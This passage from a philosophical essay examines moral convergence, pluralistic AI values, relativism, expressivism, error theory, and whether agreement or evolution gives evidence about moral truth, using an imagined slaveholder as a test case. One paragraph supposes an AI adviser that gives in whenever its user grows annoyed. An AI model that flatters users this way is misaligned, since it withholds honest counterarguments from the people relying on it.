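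Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom of convergence to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. Mathematicians can replace Euclid's assumption and get a different geometry that is just as consistent, and Leibo and colleagues think people can likewise work on AI safety without assuming convergence. The comparison shows that the axiom is optional, but not that it is false. A navigator who uses flat geometry on a long voyage will get lost because the Earth is curved, whatever he assumes. Leibo and colleagues accept that whether people converge is an empirical question, and they cite disagreements that seem to survive education, information and time to think. Those disagreements are evidence about actual people, whose reflection has been short and far from ideal.

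Leibo and colleagues' practical argument does not depend on predicting the distant future. Societies already hold together without shared values because people have courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. Someone who loses a case may accept the ruling because she thinks the procedure was legitimate, even if she still thinks she was right. They borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of moral progress as sewing together a large quilt, rather than getting a clearer view of something true and deep. They also worry that anyone who tries to identify a single correct set of values may coerce people who do not share it.

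They make four recommendations for AI:

- **Contextual grounding:** a system should know enough about its situation to behave appropriately. A rude joke might suit someone writing a comedy but not someone asking for technical support.
- **Community customisation:** different communities should be able to shape the systems they use, within limits that the wider society sets.
- **Continual adaptation:** systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval as norms change.
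- **Polycentric governance:** users, developers, platforms and regulators should share the power to decide what is appropriate.

Leibo and colleagues deny that this is relativism, because people can study rigorously which institutions prevent destructive conflict. They also accept widely held prohibitions, such as those on war crimes, as principles that protect coexistence. But institutions can prevent conflict without correcting a moral mistake. In 1820 the United States Congress admitted Missouri as a slave state and Maine as a free one, which helped to hold the country together for decades. Slaves suffered under this compromise and had no say in it. Leibo and colleagues could reply that power should have been more widely shared, but sharing power more widely would not help pigs, who cannot negotiate. Someone has to decide whose interests count before anyone can manage the conflicts between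 them.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes related work on "pluralistic" AI, which lets different groups set their own goals for a system instead of combining everyone's values. Combining them by majority vote can fail to produce a clear winner. Suppose a third of people rank three policies A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each policy then loses to another by two to one: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If people vote on two policies at a time, the order of the votes decides the winner. Separate systems avoid this problem where groups can live by different rules, but not where they must share one, such as a law on factory farming.

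*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a pluralistic AI system should keep real conflicts of value visible and be able to maintain a different view under pressure. If it changes its position, users should be able to tell whether it did so for a good reason or only to please them. This would also matter to people who hope for convergence. If Eric's AI adviser gave in whenever he became annoyed, he could reflect with it for a thousand years without hearing the best case against eating pigs.

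## Moral error without independent moral facts

If moral realism is true, Eric could reflect with an honest adviser for a thousand years and still be morally mistaken about pigs. Philosophers who reject independent moral facts have to explain what else could make a moral view mistaken.

Hale, an imaginary sugar planter who owns two hundred slaves in Jamaica in 1820, is a difficult case for all of them. He is calm, consistent and well informed. He knows that his slaves are as intelligent as he is, that they hate their lives and that many of them will die young. He thinks a man should do his best for his own family and may use force against anyone else to do it. He says that if he had been born a slave, he would try to escape, and his owner would be sensible to stop him. Few real slaveholders were so candid, but Hale's case raises the question of how someone can be morally mistaken without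 being ignorant or confused.

### Harman's implicit agreements

Gilbert Harman doubted that observation supports belief in moral facts, and thought that morality arises from implicit agreements. In *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015), a Spanish translation of a 1975 paper, he says that a group has such an agreement when each member intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to as well. An act can be wrong in relation to one agreement and not another, much as a dog can be large for a chihuahua but not for a dog.

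He limits this claim to "inner judgments", such as "she ought not to have done that". These imply that the person has a reason to act differently, and Harman assumes that reasons come from a person's own goals, desires and intentions. He writes such a judgment as Ought(A, D, C, M), which means roughly that, given considerations C and person A's motivating attitudes M, D is the act that A has the best reasons to do. One of his examples is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who grew up respecting the "family" and despising everyone else. His next job is to kill a bank manager called Ortcutt. Moral arguments only amuse the employee, so Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that he ought not to kill Ortcutt.

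Hale is in the same position, because none of his attitudes gives him a reason to free his slaves. Harman could still call Hale evil and slavery unjust, since Harman's theory does not cover those judgments. Harman thinks "Hitler ought not to have ordered the extermination of the Jews" sounds too weak because it suggests that moral considerations could have moved Hitler.

In *What is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) holds that a moral demand applies to someone who rejects it only if they do so through ignorance of non-moral facts, a failure to think something through, or a defect such as confusion or mental illness. Such a demand would apply to a slaveholder who would free his slaves if he learned how miserable they were, but not to Hale.

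A whole society can be wrong in the same limited way. Suppose the planters agree that anyone who can govern himself must be free, and all of them falsely believe that Africans cannot. Then they are all breaking their own rule. But if they simply agree that planters may own Africans, they have not misapplied their rule. Slaves who obey only out of fear are not parties to this agreement, so a slave who runs away does not violate a moral demand that applies to her.

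Harman also thinks bargaining between people of unequal power shapes these agreements. According to Lomasky's *Harman's Moral Relativism*, this is meant to explain why a doctor may not cut up one healthy patient to save five others. Everyone gains from a rule against harm, but the rich and strong would lose by a strict duty to help, so people settle on a strict rule against harm and a weak duty to help. Lomasky reports Christopher New's objection that a strong, poor man would gain nothing by promising not to harm a weak, rich one. The planters had even less to gain from a rule that protected slaves. On Harman's account, we should therefore expect their agreement to leave slaves out, and leaving them out would not be a mistake.

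Lomasky also disputes Harman's claim about language. It makes no sense to blame a car for hitting a pedestrian, because a car cannot respond to reasons. But the hired killer would understand and agree if someone told him he ought to get on with killing Ortcutt. If that makes sense, so does telling him he ought not to. Lomasky concludes that criticising the killer is usually pointless but not meaningless, and it may serve a purpose when someone else is listening. Saying "Hale ought to free his slaves" might have moved someone in Manchester to sign a petition, even though it would not have moved Hale.

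This seems right about language, but Harman could reply that the sentence makes sense but is false, because Hale has no reason to free anyone. That reply depends on his assumption that reasons come from desires. Harman did not defend this assumption in the 1975 paper, and Kantians reject it.

### Wong's limits on moralities

David Wong is a relativist who thinks a society's basic moral rules can be inadequate. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), he argues that people developed morality to make cooperation possible and to help them lead worthwhile lives. Human nature limits how a morality can do this. For example, people are partly selfish but tend to return favours, so a workable morality needs some rule of reciprocity. People also care especially about their families, so a workable morality cannot expect parents to treat their children as strangers. Wong thinks several moralities can meet such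 conditions, and that none is the single true morality. Some of them put the community first, and others put individual rights first.

Wong thinks that morality works partly through willing acceptance, so one of his conditions is that people must be able to justify its rules to those who live under them without relying on falsehoods. A planter who tells slaves that nature made them unfit for freedom fails this condition. Hale fails it too, because he uses only force and has no justification to offer them. Wong can therefore say that the planters' code is inadequate even if every planter accepts it.

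Hale could answer that his code works very well among planters, and that he no more needs a slave's acceptance than an ox's. Kitcher had similar trouble with a tribe that shares its meat fairly but raids the next valley. Wong could reply that slaves do most of the island's work and bring up many of the planters' children, so a morality for Jamaica has to include them. This is a good reply for people who already live together, but it is less convincing for the African villages that traders raided for slaves, since the planters had no need to cooperate with the villagers.

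### Blackburn on views that would not survive improvement

An expressivist can say that Hale is wrong without finding an agreement or social function that he has neglected. *Gibbardian Humility* (Lenman 2014) describes a version of expressivism on which someone who says that torture is wrong expresses an unwillingness to accept any code for her community that permits it. People can also imagine a situation where everyone, themselves included, approves of slavery, and still disapprove of slavery in that situation. Simon Blackburn thinks this is enough to make sense of the claim that slavery is wrong whatever anyone thinks. On this view, one can say that a whole society is mistaken.

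If there are no independent moral facts, it is harder to explain how people can doubt their own moral views. When Jane says that eating meat is wrong but that she might be mistaken, she cannot mean that her attitude may misdescribe such a fact. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn starts from qualities he admires, such as information, sensitivity, imagination and coherence. He thinks that other people form bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and that it would be "unpardonably smug" to assume that he never lacks them himself. On this account, Jane's doubt is the thought that she might change her mind if she had more of these qualities.

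Jane's idea of improvement may also change as she improves. *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* (Bex-Priestley, 2018) illustrates this with a great hall of imaginary observers. Jane might admire Irene, who knows more and is more sensitive. Irene might admire someone else, and so on, until the series reaches Edna, who is content with her own judgment. Jane's view is *stable* if she would keep it through any series of changes that each seemed to her an improvement when she made it.

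### Whether an expressivist can be fundamentally wrong

Andy Egan's *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007) argues that Blackburn's account fails for stable views, which are views that people would keep through any change they consider an improvement. If Hale's approval of slavery is stable, Jane can still call it a mistake, because she does not share his idea of improvement. But on Blackburn's account, her own condemnation of slavery is mistaken only if some improvement would make her abandon it, so if it is stable, it cannot be mistaken. Jane can therefore think that Hale has made what Egan calls a fundamental error, a mistake he could never correct by his own standards, but she cannot think this of herself. This asymmetry seems smug, and Hale could claim the same immunity if he became an expressivist.

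Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused changes that are improvements with changes a person would regard as improvements. Jane's standards might be poor, so her view might survive every change she would welcome but not every real improvement. Sebastian Köhler objected that this does not explain what Jane is thinking when she doubts a stable view. For an expressivist, calling a change a real improvement expresses approval of it, and the changes Jane approves of are the ones she regards as improvements.

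Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, compares Jane's doubt to doubt about whether a pen would fall if dropped. Someone can be confident that it would fall but still allow that it might not, because she has not completely ruled out some bizarre exception. Jane can likewise believe that her view would survive improvement but allow that it might not, unless she is certain that no possible improvement would change her mind. Ridge thinks such certainty would be arrogant whether or not she was an expressivist.

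Gamester (2021), in *Fallibility without Facts*, points out that Ridge's account does not quite answer Egan. Ridge shows how Jane can think "my view is stable, but it might be mistaken", but not how she can think "my view might be both stable and mistaken". Similarly, a person can believe that a pen would fall and admit that it might not, but she cannot think that it might both fall and not fall. Bex-Priestley makes a related argument that even if expressivists are not sure that any of their judgments is stable, they must accept the conditional "if my judgment is stable, then it is true", which realists can reject.

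Other replies try to show that the asymmetry is harmless. Lenman considers smugness a vice in moral conversation, the opposite extreme from having no confidence in one's convictions. An expressivist can avoid it by showing as much humility as she expects from others. Like Allan Gibbard, he thinks moral talk needs only a modest kind of objectivity, enough to help people work out how to live together. Gamester reports that Lenman also imagines aliens with a horrible morality on a distant planet, and sees no point in insisting that they are wrong and he is right. Gamester replies that the aliens might come to Earth. Hale already lives among the people he has enslaved.

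Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons point out that it can be reasonable to keep a view when an equally capable person disagrees. But this does not explain how Jane could think the other person might be right, which was Egan's question.

Bex-Priestley accepts the asymmetry. Jane can still think any of her moral views might be false and that many people are better judges than she is. She only has to deny that she has false views she could never correct in ways she would accept. He thinks this is an advantage, because a realist has to explain why people like Jane have access to the moral truth and a coherent Caligula does not. His account describes ordinary doubt well, but by the same reasoning Hale must conclude that his approval of slavery is correct if it is stable.

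In Gamester's own solution, Jane should not favour her outlook merely because it is hers. Roughly, she should count an outlook as reasonable if it is no worse than hers by the standards she would adopt after successful reflection. A moral judgment is determinately correct if reflection from every reasonable outlook favours it. If two reasonable outlooks lead to permanently opposed conclusions, the question has no determinate answer, just as there may be no answer to whether a reddish-orange patch is red. Jane and Eric's disagreement about meat could be such a case, although Gamester suspects that people who defend eating meat would, or at least could, change their minds with enough information, sensitivity and coherence.

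Jane can exclude Hale's outlook because, by her standards, he lacks sensitivity. But if Hale admires toughness, he can exclude hers as sentimental. Gamester's solution stops Jane from unfairly favouring herself over people she respects, but it gives her and Hale no shared way to find out which of them is wrong.

### What follows from the planter's own values

Street's view that a person's reasons depend on her own values still leaves room for moral mistakes. She is mistaken if she accepts a judgment that does not follow from those values and the non-moral facts. Suppose Hale has a neighbour, Price, who believes that nobody should live off another person's unpaid work. Price makes an exception for slaves only because he thinks they are hardly aware of their condition. He is wrong about what they feel, so his own values count against his owning them. This would be true even if he never noticed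 and everyone on the island agreed with him, so a whole society can be mistaken by its members' own standards.

Street thinks a person can claim to value something without valuing it. If Price says that he wants above all to save his sick daughter, but knowingly refuses to pay a shilling for the only medicine that would cure her, he does not really value her life, because valuing an end involves recognising a reason to take the necessary means. But this requirement does not require anyone to value any particular end, so it cannot show that Hale is mistaken. Like the ideally coherent Caligula, Hale has reasons to act on values that almost everyone else hates. Hale's slaves have reasons to escape or overthrow him, whether or not he accepts those reasons.

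Christine Korsgaard thinks that even Hale must value other people's freedom, because of what it is to be an agent. Her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) runs roughly as follows:

1. Hale can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so he needs reasons for acting.
2. He gets many of these reasons from how he thinks of himself, for example as a planter and a father.
3. He could stop identifying with either role, but he would still need some conception of himself to give him reasons. He therefore has reason to care about such roles because he is a reflective being who needs them.
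4. If he values anything, he must value this reflective nature, which Korsgaard calls his humanity.
5. His slaves have the same nature, so he must value theirs too.

The fifth step is the most doubtful. Hale seems able to value his own humanity because it is his, just as he can value his own life without valuing everyone's. Korsgaard replies that reasons are not private. If a slave asks Hale how he would like being treated this way, she argues, Hale can't help understanding the question as a demand that he stop. But Hale can answer that he would hate it and would resist, as the slave does. He would then be recognising that the slave has a reason to resist without accepting that he himself has a reason to stop.

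The realist David Enoch objects more generally that even if nobody can avoid being an agent, it does not follow that anyone should care about the standards of agency, just as someone who finds himself in a chess game may not care about winning. Korsgaard could reply that people cannot even ask what to care about without using those standards. This helps explain why Hale needs some reasons, but it does not repair the step from his own humanity to his slaves'. If that step worked, Hale and every slave society would be mistaken by a standard they could not give up.

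### Criticising moral practice when no moral claim is true

An error theorist thinks it is not true that slavery is wrong. This does not make Hale right, because "slavery is morally permissible" is also a moral claim. Isserow (2017) notes in *What to do when the world doesn't play along* that error theorists may deny that whatever is not wrong is permissible. On their view, every society that makes moral claims of this kind is mistaken, whether it keeps slaves or frees them.

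Even if there are no independent moral facts, moral beliefs can have very different effects. J. L. Mackie thought that people invented morality and can change it. In *Ethics* (1977), he described morality's purpose as counteracting the limits of human sympathy, and spent much of the book discussing what rules would serve people well. Similarly, an atheist can believe that God never ordered anyone to keep the Sabbath but find that a weekly day of rest is good for workers. An error theorist can compare how people fare where everyone regards slaves as legitimate property with how they fare elsewhere.

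An error theorist needs a standard for calling one result better, and it cannot be a moral truth. She can appeal to what people want. For example, "if you want fewer people to die on the estates, ban the whip" could be true even if no moral claim is. But if her error theory covers every claim about what anyone has reason to do, this kind of advice may also be untrue. The question of what people should do after accepting error theory may then make no sense, although Isserow argues that it still does.

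Appeals to sympathy would fail with Hale, so reformers would have to force him or pay him. Parliament did both in 1833, when it passed a law that ended slavery and set aside £20 million to compensate slaveholders but gave the slaves nothing. An error theorist can say that this worked, that a cheaper law might have worked too, or that the former slaves needed the money more. But if she calls it unjust, she is making a kind of claim that she thinks is never true.

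Isserow compares four proposals for what to do with such claims:

- **Abolitionism** is giving up moral talk altogether, and has nothing to do with the campaign against slavery.
- **Revisionism** is changing moral concepts or the way people use moral words. For example, "wrong" might come to mean something like "harmful to people who have no say".
- **Fictionalism** is keeping moral language as a useful fiction.
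- **Conservationism** is carrying on with ordinary moral talk despite its errors.

She prefers the last because she thinks the others would lose many of morality's practical benefits or be hard to carry out. *Why Moral Error Theorists Should Become Revisionary Moral Expressivists* (2015) recommends using moral language to express attitudes instead, which would avoid false moral beliefs while keeping moral motivation, disagreement and reasoning.

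Whether error theorists should keep their moral beliefs or treat morality as a fiction is partly an empirical question. The people who gave up West Indian sugar to protest slavery might not have done so if they had regarded morality as a fiction. But planters may have defended slavery more stubbornly because they believed they had a sacred right to their property. An error theorist who wants less suffering would need to know which effect was usually larger.

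### What people can test

Each of these views allows some testing against the world, but they differ about what a test can show. Someone could use the results of emancipation in Jamaica in 1838, which brought none of the predicted massacres, as follows:

| View | What the evidence can test | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Harman's relativism | Whether planters misapplied rules they accepted because they were wrong about slaves | Whether they should have accepted different basic rules |
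| Wong's relativism | Whether people can cooperate without slavery, and whether its justifications rest on falsehoods | Which of several adequate moralities to follow |
| Blackburn's expressivism | Whether someone's approval of slavery survives better information | Whose idea of improvement to use |
| Street's constructivism | Whether slavery serves a person's own values | Whether to have those values |
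| Korsgaard's constructivism | Whether slaves can reflect and govern themselves, if anyone doubts it | Whether agency requires respect for humanity |
| Error theory | Whether accepting a moral rule has the effects people want | Whether any moral rule is true |

Wong's theory uses such evidence most, because it allows people to test a basic moral rule, not just how they apply it. But the test assumes that morality has the functions he describes and that slaves are among the people morality must serve. Korsgaard's argument would give a more direct basis for condemning Hale, but it depends on reasoning about agency, so no observation of Jamaica could establish it.

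None of the evidence from 1838 would surprise Hale. He never thought that slaves were content or that they would murder everyone if freed, and he kept them because he wanted sugar. Price could learn from the same evidence that he had been wrong to own slaves, by Harman's, Blackburn's, Street's and Wong's standards. A realist can say that Hale is mistaken too, but she can't show him any new non-moral facts, because he already accepts them all.

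## When agreement or disagreement is evidence about moral truth

Even if nobody can persuade Hale, a realist might point out that almost everyone now agrees with her about slavery. A sceptic could answer that few people did for most of history, and that people still disagree about much else. Whether either observation is evidence about moral truth depends on why people hold their views.

### Mackie's argument from disagreement

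In *Ethics* (1977), J. L. Mackie began what he called the argument from relativity with the fact that moral codes vary between societies, periods, and classes within a society. He did not think this variation alone shows that there are no moral truths. Many ancient Greeks accepted slavery and most people now condemn it, but Enoch points out in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* (2008) that the Greeks may simply have been mistaken.

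Mackie thought that scientists disagree because they are guessing at explanations from too little evidence, but that moral disagreement usually has another cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* mentions his example of monogamy. He thought people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, rather than living that way because they first saw that it was right.

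Enoch sets out the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which moves from a fact to whatever would explain it best:

1. People disagree deeply about morals, both between cultures and within them.
2. The best explanation is that moral opinions reflect people's cultures and ways of life, and not an independent moral reality that some people see more clearly than others.
3. So moral opinions probably do reflect ways of life and not such a reality.

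Tersman notes that Mackie's explanation of moral disagreement does not rely on moral facts but does not rule them out either. People who approve of monogamy only because they grew up with it might still happen to be right. The explanation therefore only removes one reason to believe moral realism. It would remove another if it also explained why people agree, and Hassan describes several causes of agreement that have nothing to do with good reasons. Realists who appeal to the spread of opposition to slavery would then need evidence that moral truth contributed to it.

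Realists can also reject the second step. Enoch thinks moral disagreement is easy to explain without denying that there are moral facts, because moral questions are complicated and people reason badly, believe what suits them, and are manipulated by others. He concludes that disagreement itself provides almost no evidence against realism.

### Whether disagreement undermines moral knowledge

Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, thinks this defense of realism is too easy. Following Sarah McGrath, he distinguishes the conclusion that there are no moral facts from the conclusion that people form their moral beliefs unreliably. Enoch's list answers the first well but comes close to granting the second. If self-interest and manipulation explain why so many people have been wrong about morality, a realist has to ask whether they also explain her own beliefs.

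Suppose Jane is a realist who is certain that no race is born to serve another. She believes that sincere people in decent conditions are very likely to discover moral truths, since otherwise she would have little reason to trust herself. But whole societies rejected her view, so her being right looks like luck unless she has a theory of error that applies to them and not to her.

Smyth calls this disagreement "situated" because the question is why *we* disagree with other people, and a bias that affects everyone can't explain that. He also limits the problem to core moral beliefs. Jane could give up her opinion about tipping waiters without much loss, but giving up her belief in racial equality would mean losing one of the convictions that made realism attractive to her.

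McGrath makes a related argument about present controversies. On her principle, as Tersman reports it, Jane does not know that eating meat is wrong if Eric denies it and she has no more reason to think that he is mistaken than that she is. The principle applies even if neither of them is an ideal reasoner. It shows only that neither of them knows the answer yet, not that they could never know it.

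The argument covers fewer beliefs than it may seem to. McGrath does not treat a lone dissenter as an equal authority, so her principle applies only where competent people are fairly evenly divided. Tersman cites research suggesting that several debates in applied ethics have a clear majority on one side. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* adds that one side of an even split may be better placed to judge than the other. McGrath accepts that William Wilberforce could reasonably have thought he was better placed than the defenders of slavery, and *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* suggests that supporters of marriage equality could say the same about their opponents. Their claim is stronger if their opponents would admit that the advantage matters, and if there is a plausible reason why those opponents haven't noticed they lack it. For example, a man who has never spoken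 to a gay couple might admit that people who know some are better informed, but assume that he already knows enough.

Almost everyone believes that parents should look after their children. Disagreement about other moral questions could still count against such beliefs by revealing a fault in how people form moral beliefs generally. Philosophers call a belief *safe* if the method that produced it could not easily have produced a false one. Suppose Jane and an ancient Babylonian both absorbed their elders' views and then thought them over, but came to opposite conclusions about drowning adulterous women. Jane could perhaps easily have ended up with the Babylonian's view. If so, her method would be unreliable even for beliefs that nobody disputes.

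But Jane and the Babylonian may not have used the same method. Jane absorbed her views in a society where women could object in public, which may make her method better than the Babylonian's. Tersman thinks it is hard to define "same method" and "easily" in a way that makes the argument work.

Some anti-realists rely on disagreement among moral philosophers, who have had the time and training to get things right. Singh argues that this reasoning undermines itself. It could do so because philosophers also disagree about whether moral realism is true. If lasting disagreement among experts showed that there is no fact to find, there would be no fact about realism either, and anti-realism could not be correct.

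### Williams on agreement in science and ethics

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams asked what would best explain the end of disagreement. He allowed that all human beings might one day share an ethical outlook, but thought it would still be wrong to say that they had come to agree because they had been guided by how things are. In science, that could be the right explanation of agreement.

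The philosopher Richard Rorty objected that "how things are" explains nothing in science either. If we describe the world using our present beliefs, we can say that grass explains our beliefs about grass, but this only repeats those beliefs. If we set all our beliefs aside, we can't describe the world at all. Williams answered that we can set aside some beliefs and keep those that depend least on our own peculiarities, so that investigators very unlike us could reach them too. He called the resulting picture the "absolute conception" of the world.

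The greenness of grass would not be part of that picture, because creatures with different eyes might have no idea of green. But science can explain why grass looks green to us, and the explanation does not make us doubt our eyes. It shows that colour vision helps us find our way around the physical world. Science can also explain why vision sometimes fails, as it does in colour-blind people.

Ethical words such as "coward" and "brutality" resemble colour words up to a point. People who share such a concept can apply it rightly or wrongly and can correct their mistakes. Suppose villagers call a man a coward for running from a fire, then take the word back when they discover that he ran to fetch a ladder. Williams thinks that people who use their concepts this carefully can have ethical knowledge. His model is someone who sees that a die has come up six and would have believed it was four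 if it had come up four. He says her belief "tracks the truth", a phrase he takes from Robert Nozick.

The resemblance ends when someone asks whether "coward" is a good concept to live by. Social science might explain how the concept helps the villagers find their way around their social world, but any working set of concepts does that for some society, including a slave society. The villagers want to know whether their way of life is good compared with others, and an explanation of how the concept works does not answer that question. Williams adds that ethics has no adequate general theory of error.

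He concludes that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge. Villagers who have never questioned their concept of cowardice can know that a man is a coward. Once they begin to doubt the concept, they may lose this knowledge without gaining more general ethical knowledge in its place.

At the reflective level, Williams finds only one form of objectivity intelligible, the discovery that a certain kind of life is best for human beings, given their needs. He doubts that human nature is definite enough to single one out. Boyd's account of human goods is a similar but more optimistic project. A naturalist like Boyd or Railton can also reject, at least in part, Williams's contrast between ethics and science. If wrongness consists in neglecting people's interests, it could help explain why people come to agree about a polluted river. Williams's argument works better against realists who think that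 moral facts have no effects.

### What agreement must depend on

In Williams's die example, the observer's belief is good evidence that the die landed on six because she probably would not have believed it otherwise. Likewise, agreement on a moral claim supports the claim only if people would have been less likely to agree on it had it been false.

Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives the same result. If a claim has an 80% chance of being true, the odds in its favour are 80 to 20, or 4. When people turn out to agree on the claim, the rule is:

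odds after = odds before × (chance of this agreement if the claim is true ÷ chance of this agreement if it is false)

Agreement on a moral claim raises the odds that the claim is true only if people would be more likely to agree if it were true than if it were false. If they would be equally likely to agree either way, the ratio of those two probabilities is 1 and the odds don't change.

We can sensibly ask what would have happened if a basic moral claim had been false, even if many realists are right that true claims of this kind could not have been false. We can do the same in arithmetic. If two students separately work out that 10,403 is not a prime number, their agreement is evidence for someone who hasn't done the calculation, even though the number could never have been prime. The probabilities she uses to weigh their agreement describe her uncertainty, not different ways the number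 might have been.

Suppose Jane is 50% confident that it is wrong to keep pigs in crowded sheds, and learns that five people all think it is. Each of them, when thinking alone, has a 70% chance of getting such a question right. How confident she should become depends on how they came to agree:

| How the five came to agree | Chance of this if it is wrong | Chance of this if it isn't | Jane's confidence afterwards |
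|---|---|---|---|
| Each thought about it separately | 16.8% | 0.24% | 99% |
| One thought about it and four copied | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Their church punishes anyone who says otherwise | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Probably separately, but with a 20% chance that a shared bias made them all say it | 33.4% | 20.2% | 62% |

In the first row, the chance that all five are right is 0.7⁵, which is about 69 times the chance that all five are wrong, 0.3⁵. In the second row, five opinions provide no more evidence than one. In the third, the five opinions provide no evidence, although they are true if the sheds are wrong.

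The last row is closest to real life, because people can rarely be sure that a group has no shared bias. A 20% chance of a shared bias is enough to lower Jane's confidence from 99% to 62%. If twenty people all gave the same answer, her confidence would fall further, back to about 50%. Twenty separate thinkers who are each right 70% of the time would hardly ever be unanimous, so a shared bias would be by far the more likely explanation. If instead fourteen of the twenty said that the sheds are wrong and six disagreed, her confidence should rise above 99%, because the six dissenters would show that the group did not share the bias.

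How strongly a person's moral judgment counts as evidence also depends on which answer they would like to reach. Suppose a pig farmer has a 40% chance of concluding that the sheds are wrong if they are, and a 5% chance if they aren't. For a committed vegetarian, the chances are 99% and 80%. If Jane starts at 50%, hearing that one farmer condemns the sheds should raise her confidence to 89%, while hearing it from five vegetarians who thought separately should raise it only to 74%. For the same reason, signatures against the slave trade from Manchester, which profited from it, are better evidence than signatures from a town with nothing to lose.

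Jane still needs some way to estimate how often people get moral questions right, and she can't check their answers against a list of moral truths. Sinhababu, in *The reliable route from nonmoral evidence to moral conclusions*, proposes two ways to do it without assuming any moral claim:

- **Contradiction.** If the same way of thinking leads sixty people to call an act wrong and forty to say that it isn't, it was right at most 60% of the time, whichever side is correct.
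- **Performance elsewhere.** Wishful thinking gives poor results about sport, love and investments. A man who has paid to have his head frozen after death can't reasonably say that wishful thinking has never yet misled him about frozen heads. A moral belief that comes from wishful thinking deserves no more trust.

Sinhababu applies the same reasoning to reliable processes. People had checked Galileo's telescope only on things like distant ships, but it was reasonable to trust what it showed of Jupiter's moons. An error theorist will reply that a telescope is reliable about moons only if there are moons to see. The proposal does more to expose bad moral thinking than to show that good moral thinking discovers facts. But it is useful even to someone who doubts that moral facts exist, because it identifies which kinds of agreement to discount.

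### Street's evolutionary dilemma

Evolution could have biased everyone's moral judgments in the same way. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, lists judgments that people accept nearly everywhere, such as that we have more duty to help our own children than to help strangers, and that someone who has treated us well deserves good treatment in return. She asks why people don't think that they should harm those who help them, or that kindness deserves punishment. Creatures with such values would have left few descendants.

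Street thinks that people inherit tendencies simpler than finished moral judgments, and that natural selection acted on these tendencies. One example is the pull a bird feels to feed its young. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some pull to help another chimpanzee that has groomed them or shared food. Our ancestors already had such tendencies when they acquired language and could ask what they had reason to do, and their reflection started from them. Street admits that the details are speculative.

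Street poses a dilemma for realists who think that truths about value do not depend on anyone's attitudes. They have to say whether the evolution of our values was related to these truths, and she thinks either answer is a problem for their view.

If the evolutionary pressures that shaped our values had nothing to do with moral truth, our values would match it only by a remarkable coincidence. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the course. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) explain the worry with an example inspired by Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You now have no reason to believe it until you look it up. The discovery doesn't show that the belief is false, and one species of baobab does grow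 wild in Australia.

If moral truths did influence how our values evolved, the natural suggestion is that ancestors who could perceive them survived better. That is a scientific claim, and Street thinks there is a better, simpler one. Ancestors who felt moved to feed their children had more surviving children because the children got fed. Adding that there really was an independent reason to feed them explains nothing more. By contrast, someone who believed there was a tiger in the long grass was more likely to survive *because* there was one, so the truth of the belief is part of the explanation.

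This is a serious problem under the test for agreement. If natural selection would have led people to value their children whether or not children matter independently of what anyone values, the fact that nearly everyone values their children is no evidence that children matter in that way. Street avoids the problem by denying that what matters is independent of what people value. On her constructivist view, people's reasons depend on their values, so it is no coincidence that the two match.

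Evolution best explains agreement on attitudes that people have long shared, and does little to explain why opinion turned against slavery within a few generations. Dale and Saad mention an argument by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer that evolution casts doubt on egoism but not on impartial concern for everyone. Natural selection would hardly favour equal concern for strangers, so people who arrive at it are a little like the pig farmer who condemns his own sheds. But they may have reached it by extending feelings that evolved for relatives and friends, in which case evolution influenced their conclusion too.

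### Whether realists can explain the match

David Enoch answers Street in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010). He thinks our values may match the moral truth in the way that two clocks can show the same time without affecting each other, if someone set them both. If survival is at least somewhat good, then what helps people survive is usually good to that extent. Natural selection also led people to think well of what helps them survive. Their beliefs therefore tend to be roughly right, even though the moral truth did not cause those beliefs or depend on them. People can then improve them by reasoning.

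Critics usually object that Enoch assumes what is in question, because evolution would have led us to believe that survival is good whether or not it was true. Enoch could reply that everyone has to start from some assumptions. Scientists who explain why eyesight is reliable rely on facts they learned by using their eyes, and few people think this makes the explanation worthless.

Research on eyesight, however, could have undermined our trust in it, and in part it did, by revealing blind spots and illusions. It is hard to see how Enoch's argument could undermine the moral beliefs of any creature that approves of its own survival. Charles Darwin imagined that if people had evolved in the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A philosopher among them could argue that the survival of the hive is good, that killing brothers promotes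 it, and that her people's moral beliefs are therefore roughly right. Enoch might accept that such killing would be right for creatures who lived like that, but then his argument supports their moral beliefs exactly as much as it supports ours.

Enoch shows that a realist who already has reason to trust some of her moral beliefs can reconcile them with evolution. But his argument does not make widespread agreement about the value of survival new evidence, because people would have agreed about it whether or not survival was valuable.

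Other realists give the answer that Street thought was bad science, that our moral attitudes evolved to track moral facts. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to this view fail and that it is less implausible than most people have assumed. Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser defend a limited version in *Evolution and Moral Realism*. They propose that moral facts are facts about which rules and habits help people cooperate. Our ancestors depended on each other for food and safety, so those who could tell which practices would keep a group working together had an advantage, just as those who noticed tigers did. Sterelny and Fraser think moral beliefs track these facts only partly, because moral codes also serve other purposes, such as marking who belongs to the group.

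This version passes the test for agreement, because fewer groups would have kept a rule against theft if it did not help people cooperate. So the widespread approval of respect for property that Curry and colleagues found is some evidence that the rule helps people cooperate. Street's objection is also weaker here, because facts about cooperation plainly affect who survives.

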